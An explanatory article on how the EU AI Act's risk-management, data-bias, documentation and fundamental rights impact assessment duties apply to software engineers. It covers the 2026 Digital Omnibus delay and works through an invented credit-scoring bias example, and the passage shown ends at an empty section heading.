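# Ethical and societal impact assessment under the European AI Act, and what it asks of software engineers

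## What the AI Act requires, of whom, and from when

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages, with the last main stage due in August 2028. The Act bans a handful of practices, puts duties on those who build or use AI for sensitive purposes such as hiring and lending, and sets separate rules for large general-purpose models. It also applies to developers outside the Union, such as one in California, if they sell a system in Europe or if someone in Europe uses the system's output.

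No article of the Act imposes an "ethical and societal impact assessment". An engineer who receives a request for one "under the AI Act" has to work out which of several narrower duties the request refers to. Four of them do most of the work:

- Under Article 9, the developer of a high-risk system must find, estimate and reduce the risks it poses to health, safety and fundamental rights. Article 11 requires a technical file that demonstrates this.
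- Under Article 27, certain organisations must assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use a high-risk system.
- Under Article 55, the developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic risks".
- Under Article 35 of the GDPR, the Union's data protection law, anyone planning a risky use of personal data must assess it beforehand. This duty is older than the AI Act and continues alongside it.

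These four duties cover less than an ethics board would discuss. Three concern harm to people's health, safety or rights. Only the duty concerning powerful general-purpose models extends to "society as a whole", a phrase from the Act's definition of systemic risk.

### From ethics guidelines to binding law

The ethical vocabulary came before the Act. In 2018 the European Commission, the Union's executive, appointed a High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, which published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* in April 2019. The guidelines contain seven requirements: human oversight, technical robustness, privacy and data governance, transparency, fairness, accountability, and societal and environmental well-being. The legislators later listed these in the Act's preamble (reprinted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 27*).

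In July 2020 the group turned the requirements into the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI), a questionnaire for development teams to complete themselves. The questions on societal and environmental well-being cover the system's environmental footprint and its effects on jobs, skills, society at large and democracy. The group also advised teams to assess the impact on fundamental rights before starting the list. ALTAI is probably the closest the Union has come to producing an official ethical and societal impact assessment, but completing it was voluntary and no authority read the answers.

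The Union then opted for binding rules, whereas regulators around the world have mostly issued ethics guidelines and recommendations, as the legal scholar Smuha observes in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*. The legislators also shifted the focus from ethics to health, safety and fundamental rights. In one of the Act's recitals, available as DATUREX's *Recital 7* (2024), they call for common rules to protect all three and add that these rules should take the 2019 guidelines into account. Recitals are the numbered explanations that precede a law's articles. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but recitals create no duties of their own.

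Much of the guidelines' content survived in the articles. Human oversight became Article 14, robustness Article 15 and transparency Article 13. Data governance became Article 10, which also requires checks for bias. Accountability roughly corresponds to the duties to keep records and run a quality management system, but none of the requirements for high-risk systems corresponds to societal and environmental well-being. Article 1 lists democracy, the rule of law and environmental protection among the things the Act should protect, but the risk management required by Article 9 covers only health, safety and fundamental rights. Most of the remaining content went into Article 95, on voluntary codes of conduct. According to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, these codes can cover elements of the ethics guidelines and the impact of AI on environmental sustainability.

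A company that sells recruitment software will have to examine whether the software disadvantages women or older applicants, but will not have to examine how it affects employment among recruiters.

### Provider and deployer

The Act assigns most of its duties to providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority for anything other than private purposes. If a software company sells its CV-sorting software to a supermarket chain that uses it to screen applicants, the software company is the provider and the supermarket chain is the deployer.

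One organisation can be both provider and deployer. A bank whose engineers build a credit score for the bank's own use has both sets of duties. An organisation's role can also change. Under Article 25, an employer that sets up a general chatbot to rank job applicants becomes a provider, with all of a provider's duties, because it has given the system a new, high-risk purpose.

Much therefore depends on the system's intended purpose. Article 3, as marked up with the latest changes in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines this as the use the provider specifies, including the context and conditions of use. Evidence of that purpose includes the instructions, technical documentation and sales material, so a line in a brochure can widen the set of risks that an engineering team has to assess.

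### High-risk systems and fundamental rights

An AI system can be classed as high-risk in two ways. It normally counts as high-risk if it is meant for one of the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act. It can also count if it is a safety component of a product that is covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I and needs an outside check before sale. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives CV sorting, credit scoring and exam scoring as examples of the first kind, and robot-assisted surgery as an example of the second.

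Under Article 6(3), a provider may conclude that a system with a listed use is not high-risk because it poses no significant risk, for instance when it only performs a narrow procedural task. The provider must then document that judgement and register the system in a public EU database. The judgement amounts to a small impact assessment, made by the party with the most to gain from finding no significant risk.

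Fundamental rights are the rights in the EU Charter, such as privacy, non-discrimination, fair working conditions and an effective remedy. For example, exam-scoring software that marks down pupils who write in a second language affects their rights to education and non-discrimination. If pupils cannot find out why their mark was low, or cannot contest it, their right to a remedy is also affected.

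The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Product engineers have long estimated both for physical injuries, such as a hand crushed in a machine. They have no comparable scale for harm to a right such as non-discrimination, and the Act does not provide one.

### Conformity assessment, harmonised standards and the presumption of conformity

Before a high-risk system goes on sale or into use, its provider must complete a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the Act's requirements. For most of the listed uses, the provider does the assessment itself, and only biometric systems among them can require an outside body.

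A harmonised standard is a European technical standard that the standards organisations write at the Commission's request to support a law. Once the Commission has cited the standard in the Official Journal, a provider that follows it has a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities treat the requirements the standard covers as met unless there is evidence to the contrary. The same system already applies to toys. A manufacturer that builds and tests a teddy bear to the European toy safety standards does not have to make its own case from scratch that a child cannot pull the eyes off.

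Following a standard is voluntary, but a provider that uses its own methods has to persuade an authority that they are good enough, and the Act leaves a lot open, including how much residual risk is acceptable. The deployer's assessment under Article 27 falls outside this arrangement because a conformity assessment covers only the requirements for the system itself.

### The timetable after the Digital Omnibus

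The Act's high-risk duties begin on 2 December 2027 for listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed both when it entered into force on 27 July 2026.

The postponement covers only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III of the Act, which set out which systems are high-risk, the requirements for those systems, and the duties of providers and deployers. The articles on conformity assessment and registration are in a later section and still apply from the general date of 2 August 2026, but in practice they have no systems to apply to until the classification rules take effect.

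Other parts of the Act already apply. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the first prohibitions began to apply in February 2025, the duties for general-purpose models in August 2025 and the transparency rules in August 2026. Providers of the most advanced models have had to assess and reduce systemic risks since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce that duty since 2 August 2026, according to its *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. As of December 2026, this systemic-risk assessment is the only one of the Act's own impact assessments that is legally required.

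Article 111(2) exempts high-risk systems that reach the market before the new dates, unless their design later changes significantly. According to the Omnibus recitals, the relevant date is when the first unit of a given type and model reaches the market. If a vendor first sells a credit-scoring product in November 2027 and never alters its design, a bank that buys a copy in 2029 would seem not to need to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment for it, because the exemption covers deployers as well as providers. The exemption ends on 2 August 2030 for systems meant for public authorities.

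Software rarely goes unchanged for years, so the definition of a significant change matters. Recital 177 of the Act equates it in substance with a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider did not plan for in the initial conformity assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. Older systems never went through a conformity assessment, so there is no record of what their providers planned for, and disputes over whether routine retraining counts as a significant change look likely.

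The Omnibus altered more than dates. In the signed version, the European Union's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), several changes affect the people who do the assessing:

- AI in machinery leaves the Act's direct high-risk regime. The Commission must write matching requirements into the machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028.
- For other regulated products, such as medical devices, the Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 which of the Act's duties can fall away because product law already protects people at least as well. Teams in those sectors do not yet know their final list of duties.
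- Small mid-caps, companies somewhat larger than the small and medium-sized enterprises that already had this option, may supply their technical documentation on a simplified form.
- When someone turns an existing system into a high-risk one, the original provider must share documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and technical access for testing. It escapes this duty if it had clearly ruled out high-risk use.

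### The dispute over the delay

The Parliament and the Council postponed the high-risk duties, citing in the recitals late standards, the late establishment of national authorities, and a compliance burden "heavier than expected". They argue that starting on time would have raised costs without justification and put the effective application of the rules in doubt. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), dated 19 November 2025, would have tied the start of the duties to the availability of standards and guidance, with the two current dates as the latest possible. The Parliament and the Council kept the dates but dropped the link, so the duties will start whether or not the standards exist. The law firm Freshfields, in *EU AI Act unpacked #34* (2026), agrees that the original date was hard to meet without standards. It also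 warns clients against treating the extra time as a reason to wait, since risk management and documentation take a long time to build and the duties remain.

In June 2026 European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights organisations, and eight partners including Amnesty International urged the Parliament to vote the amendment down. Their joint paper, *The AI Omnibus* (EDRi, 2026), argues that the delay will expose people to high-risk systems in workplaces, schools, policing and welfare for longer without the promised safeguards. It also argues that the delay does not give companies and public bodies the intended legal certainty, because they still have to prepare. Timely guidance and properly funded authorities, it says, would have served them better.

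The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), a co-signatory, had made similar points a month earlier in *AI Omnibus* (2026). It expects providers of non-compliant systems to rush them onto the market before December 2027 to use the exemption for older systems. It also objects that the Commission prepared the change through "reality check" meetings, to which it invited mainly companies, and without a proper study of the effects on fundamental rights. The Omnibus also softened the duty to train staff in AI, and ECNL worries that poorly trained staff will write weaker assessments. Both organisations were nonetheless relieved that the fundamental rights impact assessment survived, since some in industry had wanted to remove it.

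The argument from missing standards is a good one for providers, who in August 2026 would have had to guess what authorities would accept, and perhaps redo the work later. It is much weaker for Article 27, because a deployer's assessment doesn't depend on any harmonised standard. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that prepares guidance on the Act, is due to support that assessment with a questionnaire template. The absence of national authorities is a better argument for Article 27, because deployers have to notify an authority of the results, but it hardly prevents a welfare office from doing the assessment. The text of the exemption plainly creates an incentive for the predicted rush to market. How many systems will avoid the obligations depends on how often vendors redesign their products and how strictly authorities interpret "significant".

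### The duties that concern impacts

The article numbers below refer to the 2024 Act, and the dates are as amended by the Omnibus. AGORA's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) is an unofficial plain-text copy of the 2024 Act. Where a row has two dates, the earlier applies to listed uses and the later to AI in regulated products.

| Article | Who must act | Which impacts | Resulting document | Date |
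|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6(3)–(4) and 49(2) | Provider who judges a listed system not to be high-risk | Significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights | Written assessment and entry in the EU database | 2 December 2027 |
| 9 | Provider of a high-risk system | Health, safety, fundamental rights | Risk management records | 2 December 2027; 2 August 2028 |
| 10 | Provider of a high-risk system | Bias that may harm health, safety or rights, or lead to discrimination | Data governance records | 2 December 2027; 2 August 2028 |
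| 11 and Annex IV | Provider of a high-risk system | Risks covered by Article 9 | Technical documentation | 2 December 2027; 2 August 2028 |
| 27 | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and users of AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance | Fundamental rights | Fundamental rights impact assessment, with notice to the market surveillance authority | 2 December 2027 |
| 35 GDPR | Whoever decides on a risky use of personal data, often the deployer | Rights and freedoms of the people concerned | Data protection impact assessment | Since May 2018 |
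| 73 | Provider of a high-risk system | Death or serious harm to health, breaches of fundamental rights law, disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment | Report of a serious incident | In practice, with the other high-risk duties |
| 53 and Annex XI | Provider of a general-purpose AI model | Energy consumption | Technical documentation of the model | 2 August 2025; 2 August 2027 for models already on the market |
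| 55 | Provider of a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk | Public health, safety, security, fundamental rights, society as a whole | Record of systemic risk assessment and mitigation | 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| 40(2) | Commission and European standards organisations | Use of energy and other resources | Standards for reporting and documentation | No fixed date |
| 95 | Anyone, voluntarily | Ethics guidelines, environmental sustainability | Code of conduct | None |

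## The provider's risk file and technical documentation

The team that builds a high-risk system does most of its impact assessment under Article 9, on risk management, and shows that it has done so in the technical documentation required by Article 11. Article 10 adds a duty to examine the data for bias, and Article 13 adds a duty to warn the deployer. The Digital Omnibus amended Articles 10 and 11 and left Articles 9 and 13 unchanged, according to the Official Journal text on EUR-Lex.

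### Risk management under Article 9

The provider must run a documented process, called a "risk management system", for the whole life of the AI system. The team first lists the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when customers use the system for its intended purpose. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns this step into numbered questions for a hiring system, including which fundamental rights the system is most likely to affect. Asking about rights separately helps because a list of technical faults, such as missing data, does not show whom the faults harm.

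Next, the team estimates how likely and how severe each risk is. The estimate must also cover risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse, which Article 3 defines as use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. For example, on a busy day, a recruiter told to read every application may open only the ten that the software ranks highest.

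Article 9(5) requires the provider to reduce the risks "identified and evaluated" under the whole of paragraph 2. This makes it hard to argue that a provider must estimate the risks of misuse but need not reduce them. The drafting leaves some room for that argument, because the provision on identifying risks mentions only the intended purpose, and the duty to adopt measures refers back to the risks identified there. It is safer for the provider to treat misuse like any other hazard.

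The Act does not explain how to calculate a risk. According to *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026), the Commission presented no specific method in either its 2021 impact assessment for the Act or its guidelines since. Researchers have proposed many methods, but *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* (Irigoyen, Daza et al., 2026) found that these are often theoretical or limited to one domain, without thorough testing in different organisations. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) uses international standards such as ISO/IEC 23894 for now and expects the draft European standard prEN 18228 to provide a firmer structure.

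*Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025) proposes deriving risk from four factors: the hazard, the exposure to it, the vulnerability of those exposed and the response. This gives a development team more to work with than a grid of probability and severity, because the team can find facts about each factor. The team still has to decide how serious an infringement of a right is.

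Once the team has estimated the risks, it chooses measures in a fixed order. It must first remove or reduce each risk through design, as far as technically feasible. Where a risk remains, it adds controls, such as a human check. It also informs deployers and, where appropriate, trains them, allowing for what they are likely to know already. A warning in the manual therefore cannot replace a feasible change to the model. Cost does not appear in the Act's paragraph on these measures, although a provider will surely raise it when arguing about what is feasible.

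Article 9 also requires tests before the system goes on the market, against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that the team has set in advance. Otherwise, the team could look at the results first and pick a threshold that its model passes.

Someone then has to judge whether the residual risk is acceptable, both for each hazard and for the system as a whole. The Act does not specify who makes this judgment or define "acceptable". In most cases the provider will decide, because it carries out its own conformity assessment.

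The cycle then repeats with data on how the system performs in use. The provider collects these data under Article 72 and has to evaluate any new risks they reveal. The Omnibus removed the Commission's power to impose a template for the monitoring plan, and the Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027.

Article 9(3) limits this work to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through development, design or technical information. If a bank buys a credit-scoring system and then dismisses its loan officers, the dismissals do not belong in the vendor's risk file. A bank that builds its own system avoids some of the paperwork, because complying with financial services law satisfies most of Article 17's requirements for a quality management system. That exemption does not cover the risk management system, so the bank still has to do everything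 described above.

### Bias in the data

Article 10 requires the provider to examine its training, validation and testing data for biases likely to affect health, safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to unlawful discrimination. The provider must take measures to detect, prevent and mitigate those biases. It must also record its assumptions about what the data measure, and any gaps that prevent compliance.

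Those assumptions matter in lending because a bank's default records cover only the applicants it accepted. Refused applicants leave no repayment history, so a model trained on these records cannot learn that some of them would have repaid. A later model trained on the loans this one approves will have the same gap. Article 10 specifically mentions this kind of feedback, in which a system's outputs influence its later inputs.

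To check whether a model treats ethnic groups differently, a team usually has to know which group each person belongs to. Data protection law puts ethnic origin among the "special categories" of personal data and restricts its use. The AI Act's exception for detecting bias used to be in Article 10(5). The Omnibus moved it to a new Article 4a and extended it to deployers and to providers of systems that are not high-risk.

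The provider may use such data only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must protect the data, control access to them, keep them from other parties and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends. It must also record why it needed them. Recital 9 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that the exception applies ahead of the high-risk duties so that providers can prepare. A team with a product due in December 2027 can therefore test for ethnic bias now.

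### What goes into the technical file and the instructions

The provider must complete the technical documentation before the system goes on the market and keep it up to date. Annex IV sets the minimum content, and several items concern impacts directly. As set out in Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the Act, they include:

- the foreseeable unintended outcomes of the system, and the sources of risk to health, safety and fundamental rights, and of discrimination;
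- the system's accuracy for the specific groups on which the deployer will use it;
- the metrics for "potentially discriminatory impacts", with test reports that the responsible people have dated and signed;
- the main design choices, what the system optimises for, and any trade-offs the team made to meet the Act's requirements;
- a detailed description of the risk management system, and the changes made over the system's life.

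This file is for authorities and, where one is involved, the outside assessment body. The provider keeps it for ten years after the system goes on the market. Deployers receive the instructions for use required by Article 13. These must describe known or foreseeable circumstances, including foreseeable misuse, that may create risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. They also give the system's accuracy and explain what human oversight it needs.

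Article 13 requires the instructions for use to include figures on the system's performance for specific groups only "when appropriate". Annex IV requires the technical documentation to include accuracy for specific groups, qualified only by a general "as applicable" at the top of the list. A provider could therefore give an authority figures that it leaves out of the instructions. People other than the deployer may also read the instructions, because Annex VIII requires most providers of listed systems to upload them to the EU database, with exceptions in areas such as policing and migration. A rejected loan applicant, for example, may be able to read the vendor's warnings to the bank, but not the risk file on which they are based.

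Smaller firms that choose the simplified documentation must use a form that the Commission is to establish, and outside assessment bodies must accept it. The form simplifies the presentation, but firms must still provide the same content, so a start-up with twelve employees still has to report potentially discriminatory impacts. How much detail the simplified files lose will depend on the form. Article 17 also lets a small provider scale its quality management system to its size, but the provider must still maintain the required level of protection.

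### What a provider may leave out

A complete file can leave out effects on society, democracy and the environment. Annex IV comes closest to covering the environment by requiring the provider to describe the computing resources used to develop, train and test the system, but the provider does not have to convert these into figures for energy use or emissions.

A lawyer could argue that the risk management duty extends to democracy and the environment, because Article 1 presents both as part of the Charter's fundamental rights. The argument is most promising for systems that aim to influence how people vote, because the Charter already protects voting rights. It looks much weaker for environmental effects such as the electricity used to compute a credit score.

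None of these articles requires a provider to consult the people its system affects. Article 9(9) requires the provider to consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18 or other vulnerable groups, but a team can do that without talking to anyone outside the company. A team building a credit-scoring system may therefore miss a risk that a local debt adviser could easily have explained.

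Teams that want to go further can use HEAT, a toolkit for providers of high-risk systems that draws on feminist ethics. *The EU AI Act in Development Practice* (Hollanek, Pi and colleagues, 2025) describes its seven work areas, one of which is for involving affected groups. HEAT also has teams justify using AI at all and treats environmental harm as inseparable from social harm. The paper leaves user testing to later publications, so it does not show that HEAT helps teams find more risks or better remedies. It cites research showing that practitioners seldom use ethics toolkits, which is why Hollanek and colleagues designed HEAT with product managers and machine learning practitioners.

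### From legal duty to engineering document

The Act prescribes what the documentation must contain but mostly lets the provider choose which documents to use. Many software teams already keep records that can hold most of this content. A hazard log, which comes from safety engineering, is a running list of possible sources of harm, each with a risk estimate, measures and a decision.

| Duty | Engineering artefact | What the team records |
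|---|---|---|
| Articles 9(2) and 9(8); Annex IV, point 2(b) | Requirement | Intended purpose, foreseeable misuse, affected groups, and test limits set before testing |
| Articles 9(2), 9(5) and 9(9); Annex IV, points 3 and 5 | Hazard log | Each risk, its estimate, measures, residual risk and the reasons for accepting it |
| Articles 10(2)–(4) and 4a; Annex IV, point 2(d) | Dataset record | Origin, assumptions, representativeness, biases, gaps, and reasons for using sensitive data |
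| Articles 9(6)–(8); Annex IV, points 2(g) and 4 | Test report | Metrics and why they fit, results by group, date and signature |
| Articles 9(5)(c) and 13(3) | Instructions for use | Purpose, accuracy, circumstances that create risk, human oversight |
| Articles 9(2)(c) and 11(1); Annex IV, points 2(f) and 6 | Change log | Planned and actual changes, new risks from use, and the tests repeated |

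The documents should refer to one another. If a hazard has no link to a test, an auditor cannot tell whether the measure worked.

### An invented example: the postcode in the credit score

The company, the bank and all the figures in this example are invented. A software company develops a model that estimates how likely an applicant is to default on a consumer loan of up to €20,000. A bank buys it and refuses applicants whose estimated risk is above a cut-off. The software company is the provider of this high-risk system, and the bank is its deployer.

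The applicant's postcode is one of the model's inputs. In this country, members of one ethnic minority live mostly in a few districts, where banks have long offered worse terms and more borrowers have defaulted. The model receives no data on ethnic origin, but the postcode is a partial proxy for it. The company adds entry H-07 to its hazard log, stating that the model may refuse minority applicants who would have repaid, which would infringe their right to non-discrimination.

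Before testing, the team chooses a metric. Among past borrowers who repaid, it will compare the share the model would have refused in the majority and in the minority. The upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the gap (the range of gaps reasonably compatible with the data) must be below 3 percentage points. The company sets this limit itself because the Act contains no figure.

The team now needs to know the borrowers' ethnic origin. Anonymous census figures describe districts and cannot show how the model treats individuals within them, so the company relies on Article 4a. It surveys past borrowers itself and does not share the answers with the bank. It divides the 20,000 replies into two test samples, each with 8,000 people from the majority and 2,000 from the minority. In each sample, 95% of both groups repaid, which leaves 7,600 majority and 1,900 minority borrowers for the comparison.

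| Version of the model | Majority: repaid, but refused by the model | Minority: repaid, but refused by the model | Gap in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, with postcode | 608 (8.0%) | 342 (18.0%) | 10.0 (8.2 to 11.8) |
| B, without postcode | 623 (8.2%) | 247 (13.0%) | 4.8 (3.2 to 6.4) |
| C, without postcode or bank branch | 646 (8.5%) | 180 (9.5%) | 1.0 (−0.5 to 2.4) |

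Version A fails badly. The bank expects 10,000 applications a year from members of the minority. If 95% of these applicants would repay, as in the sample, a gap of 10 points means the bank will refuse about 950 more of them a year. Some will borrow elsewhere at a higher rate, and those who can't find another lender will get no loan. The company rates the severity as "serious" on a scale it had to write itself.

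Deleting the postcode roughly halves the gap, but version B still fails. The team finds that the branch where an applicant opened an account reveals almost the same information as the postcode, so it removes the branch too. Version C passes when tested on the second sample, which the team has kept aside to avoid tuning the model to a single set of people.

With this change, the bank would lend to 20 more defaulters for every 10,000 loans. Of the 500 people in the second sample who defaulted, version A would have refused 330 and version C refuses 310. The team records this trade-off, as Annex IV requires, and adds a control that holds any refusal close to the cut-off until a loan officer has reviewed it.

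A gap of 1 point would still mean about 90 extra refusals a year, and a gap at the upper end of the interval would mean about 230. The sample also excludes people whom a bank had turned down, so the true gap among all applicants could be larger. The head of product and the company's lawyer accept the residual risk because the model meets the limit and the loan officers will catch some of the errors. Another company might have set the limit at 1 point, which version C would have failed, and Article 9 does not determine which limit is right.

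The entry in the file then reads:

| Field | Entry H-07 |
|---|---|
| Hazard | Location data stand in for ethnic origin |
| People and right | Minority loan applicants; non-discrimination |
| Foreseeable misuse | The bank adds a postcode rule of its own |
| First estimate | Gap of 10.0 points; about 950 extra refusals a year; "serious" |
| Measures | Removed postcode and branch; loan officer reviews borderline refusals; warning and training for the bank |
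| Evidence | Dataset record D-04; test report T-31, version C |
| Residual risk | Gap of 1.0 point (−0.5 to 2.4); no data on people whom banks had refused |
| Decision | Acceptable; signatures of head of product and legal counsel |
| Reopen if | Gap exceeds 3 points; new region; new input; retraining |

The instructions for use contain this warning to the bank:

> Use this score only for consumer loans of up to €20,000. Do not combine it with rules based on postcode, district or branch, because these can disadvantage ethnic minorities. In our tests the model refused 9.5% of minority borrowers who had repaid their loans, and 8.5% of majority borrowers who had. We had no data on people whom banks had refused. A loan officer must review every refusal that the software holds. Please measure the gap between the two groups' refusal rates every six months and tell us if it exceeds 3 percentage points.

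A year later the bank expands into another region and measures a gap of 4.1 points. Article 4a now allows the bank to take this measurement itself, under the same safeguards, but does not require it to. The bank keeps the personal data and sends the company only the overall figures. The company reopens H-07, records the finding in the change log and starts again.

### TechOps: templates for the technical documentation

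Even this small case involves a hazard log, a dataset record, a test report and a set of instructions, which all have to be consistent with one another. *TechOps* (Lucaj, Loosley and colleagues, 2025) offers three free templates for keeping such records together, one each for data, models and applications. They are meant to cover the technical documentation that the Act requires.

The data template covers where the data came from, how people cleaned and labelled them, what biases they may contain and which uses they suit. The model template covers training, performance and bias checks, and ends by stating the fairness trade-offs. The application template covers the complete system, including its Article 9 risks with their likelihood and severity, its human oversight and its monitoring after launch. Each team fills in the part it knows. The application document refers to the other two instead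 of repeating them. Teams keep every version unchanged so that an auditor can reconstruct what they knew at the time.

Lucaj and colleagues tried the templates on three real cases. The first was a dataset of skin tones for checking a clothing retailer's size recommendations. Its documentation shows that most of the people in it have light skin, so later users can see that a system may work less well for people with darker skin. The second was a model that outlines customers' bodies in photographs. It performed well across genders and skin tones but somewhat worse for certain body shapes, though its error was still smaller than a trained person typically makes with a tape measure. The third was a high-risk system that detects dangerous behaviour on construction sites.

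The body-shape case compares the model's error with that of a human doing the same job, which is a sensible way to argue about residual risk. The documentation also includes a caution that small errors can grow as they pass through the rest of the system, which leads developers to test the whole system too. A credit-scoring company could similarly compare its model with loan officers' decisions, provided it did not accept the officers' own bias as the standard.

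The group also interviewed 15 people and revised the templates three times. Thirteen of the interviewees had no legal background, and lack of awareness of the Act's documentation requirements was a theme across all thirteen. Eight raised the problem of duplicated information, so the group colour-coded the fields that people should fill in from the other templates. Seven worried that the full set would overwhelm someone with a narrow task. One found it hard to predict inappropriate uses, which Article 9 requires providers to do for foreseeable misuse.

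Two developers did not see why they should document hyperparameters, the settings that a team chooses before training a model. In the paper's example, a team that tunes a loan model only for predictive performance may end up with one that approves fewer people from marginalised groups, because they resemble applicants whom lenders rejected in the past. Documenting the settings helps an auditor see whether the team considered this risk.

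The trial is good evidence that the templates can hold real technical content and of where practitioners get stuck, but weak evidence for the paper's larger claim that the result is sufficient to certify compliance. The table of interviewees lists two academic lawyers but no auditor or regulator, and the group found some participants through other participants' contacts. The paper doesn't report comparing these teams with teams that worked without the templates, or measuring how long the templates take. Two of the three cases involve clothing recommendations, which are not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. Lucaj and colleagues concede that the templates are unlikely to fit every sector and that such thorough documentation may be too time-consuming to maintain.

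The proposed remedy is automation, because developers will mostly record only what their tools can capture while they code. That would work well for training settings, data versions and test results. In the invented credit score example, automation would have captured the 1.0-point gap, but someone would still have had to write down why it was acceptable.

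## The fundamental rights impact assessment and the Commission's draft template

The company that built the invented credit score could test its model and warn the bank about the gap that remained. It could not know how long the bank's loan officers spend on a borderline refusal, or whether anyone else in the area lends to the people the bank turns down. Article 27 of the Act assigns that part of the work to the deployer, here the bank, as a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA). Recital 93, as it appears in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27 Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment for High-Risk AI Systems*, explains that deployers know the context of use and the people in it, so they can find risks that the provider did not foresee.

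The Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act contained no such duty, and the European Parliament added it during the negotiations. *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (Mantelero, 2024) examines how the duty arose and which criteria a method for it should meet. Mantelero, a professor at the Polytechnic University of Turin, has since written such a method.

### Which deployers must make the assessment

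Article 27 applies only to the sensitive uses in Annex III, and it leaves out one of them, the safety of critical infrastructure such as electricity supply and road traffic. It binds these deployers:

- bodies governed by public law, such as a city council or a public university;
- private organisations that provide public services;
- anyone who uses AI to score the credit of individuals, or to assess risk and set prices for individuals' life and health insurance.

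| Deployer and system | FRIA? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| City council that sorts CVs | Yes | Public body, listed use |
| Supermarket chain that sorts CVs | No | Private company, no public service |
| Bank that scores consumers for loans | Yes | Article 27 names this use |
| Car insurer that prices policies | No | Article 27 names only life and health insurance |
| Private school that marks exams | Probably | Recital 96 gives education as a public service |
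| Public hospital with a surgical robot | No | High-risk as a regulated product, not under Annex III |
| Public grid operator that controls electricity supply | No | Critical infrastructure is exempt |

An applicant whom the software wrongly rejects loses a job whether the employer is the council or the supermarket chain, but only the council has to assess that harm under Article 27. The supermarket chain may still need a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) for its use of applicants' personal data.

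It is least certain whether the obligation covers private providers of public services. Recital 96 mentions education, healthcare, social services, housing and the administration of justice, but a commercial language school that uses AI to mark its certificate exams could argue that it sells courses and has no public task.

### What the assessment must contain

Article 27(1) has six items. As A&O Shearman's *Zooming in on AI* groups them, (a) to (c) describe the use, (d) assesses the risks, and (e) and (f) cover oversight and what happens when something goes wrong.

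The deployer has the legal duty, but the people who fill in the form will need answers from engineers on almost every item. The table shows this for the bank in the invented example and adds some more invented details.

| Article 27(1) | What the bank writes | What engineers supply |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Processes in which the deployer will use the system | The score comes after the identity check; a loan officer can overrule a borderline refusal | Data flow, cut-off, any rules the bank has added to the score |
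| (b) Period and frequency of use | Three years; about 50,000 applications a year | Expected volume, dates for retraining and retirement |
| (c) People and groups likely to be affected | Applicants, including the ethnic minority and young people with short credit histories; families who depend on the loan | Numbers in each group where the law allows it; groups with little test data |
| (d) Specific risks of harm to them | Wrongful refusal: 9.5% of minority borrowers who had repaid, against 8.5% of majority borrowers; few other lenders in two districts | Results by group, known failure conditions, gaps in the data |
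| (e) Human oversight, following the instructions for use | One officer reviews every refusal that the software holds, about ten a day | The hold function, what the officer sees on screen, a log of overrides |
| (f) Measures if the harm occurs, with internal governance and complaints | A named manager can stop use of the score; refused applicants can ask for a new decision | An off switch, a manual fallback, records that let staff reconstruct a decision |

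The vendor's engineers supply the test results through the instructions for use that Article 13 requires. The bank's own engineers know the volumes, the added rules and the logs. The instructions may leave out results for specific groups, so a bank that needs those results should ask for them before it signs the contract.

These technical answers can change the assessment. If the bank allows its officer one hour a day to review ten held refusals, each applicant gets six minutes. If the log records the officer confirming 99% of the refusals, the oversight in item (e) probably adds little.

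Article 27 does not require the deployer to rate how likely or severe a harm is, decide whether it is acceptable, or show that using AI is necessary, all of which an engineer might expect. Item (f) covers measures for when a risk materialises, whereas Article 9 requires the provider to reduce risks beforehand. A bank could therefore comply with Article 27 by accurately describing a serious risk and then going ahead.

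Other provisions limit that freedom. Discrimination law applies whatever the FRIA contains. Under Article 26(5), a deployer must also suspend a system if it has reason to think that using it as instructed creates a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights beyond what is reasonable and acceptable. An honest FRIA could provide that reason, so a deployer that wants to avoid suspending its system has some incentive to write a vague one.

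### First use, updates and notification

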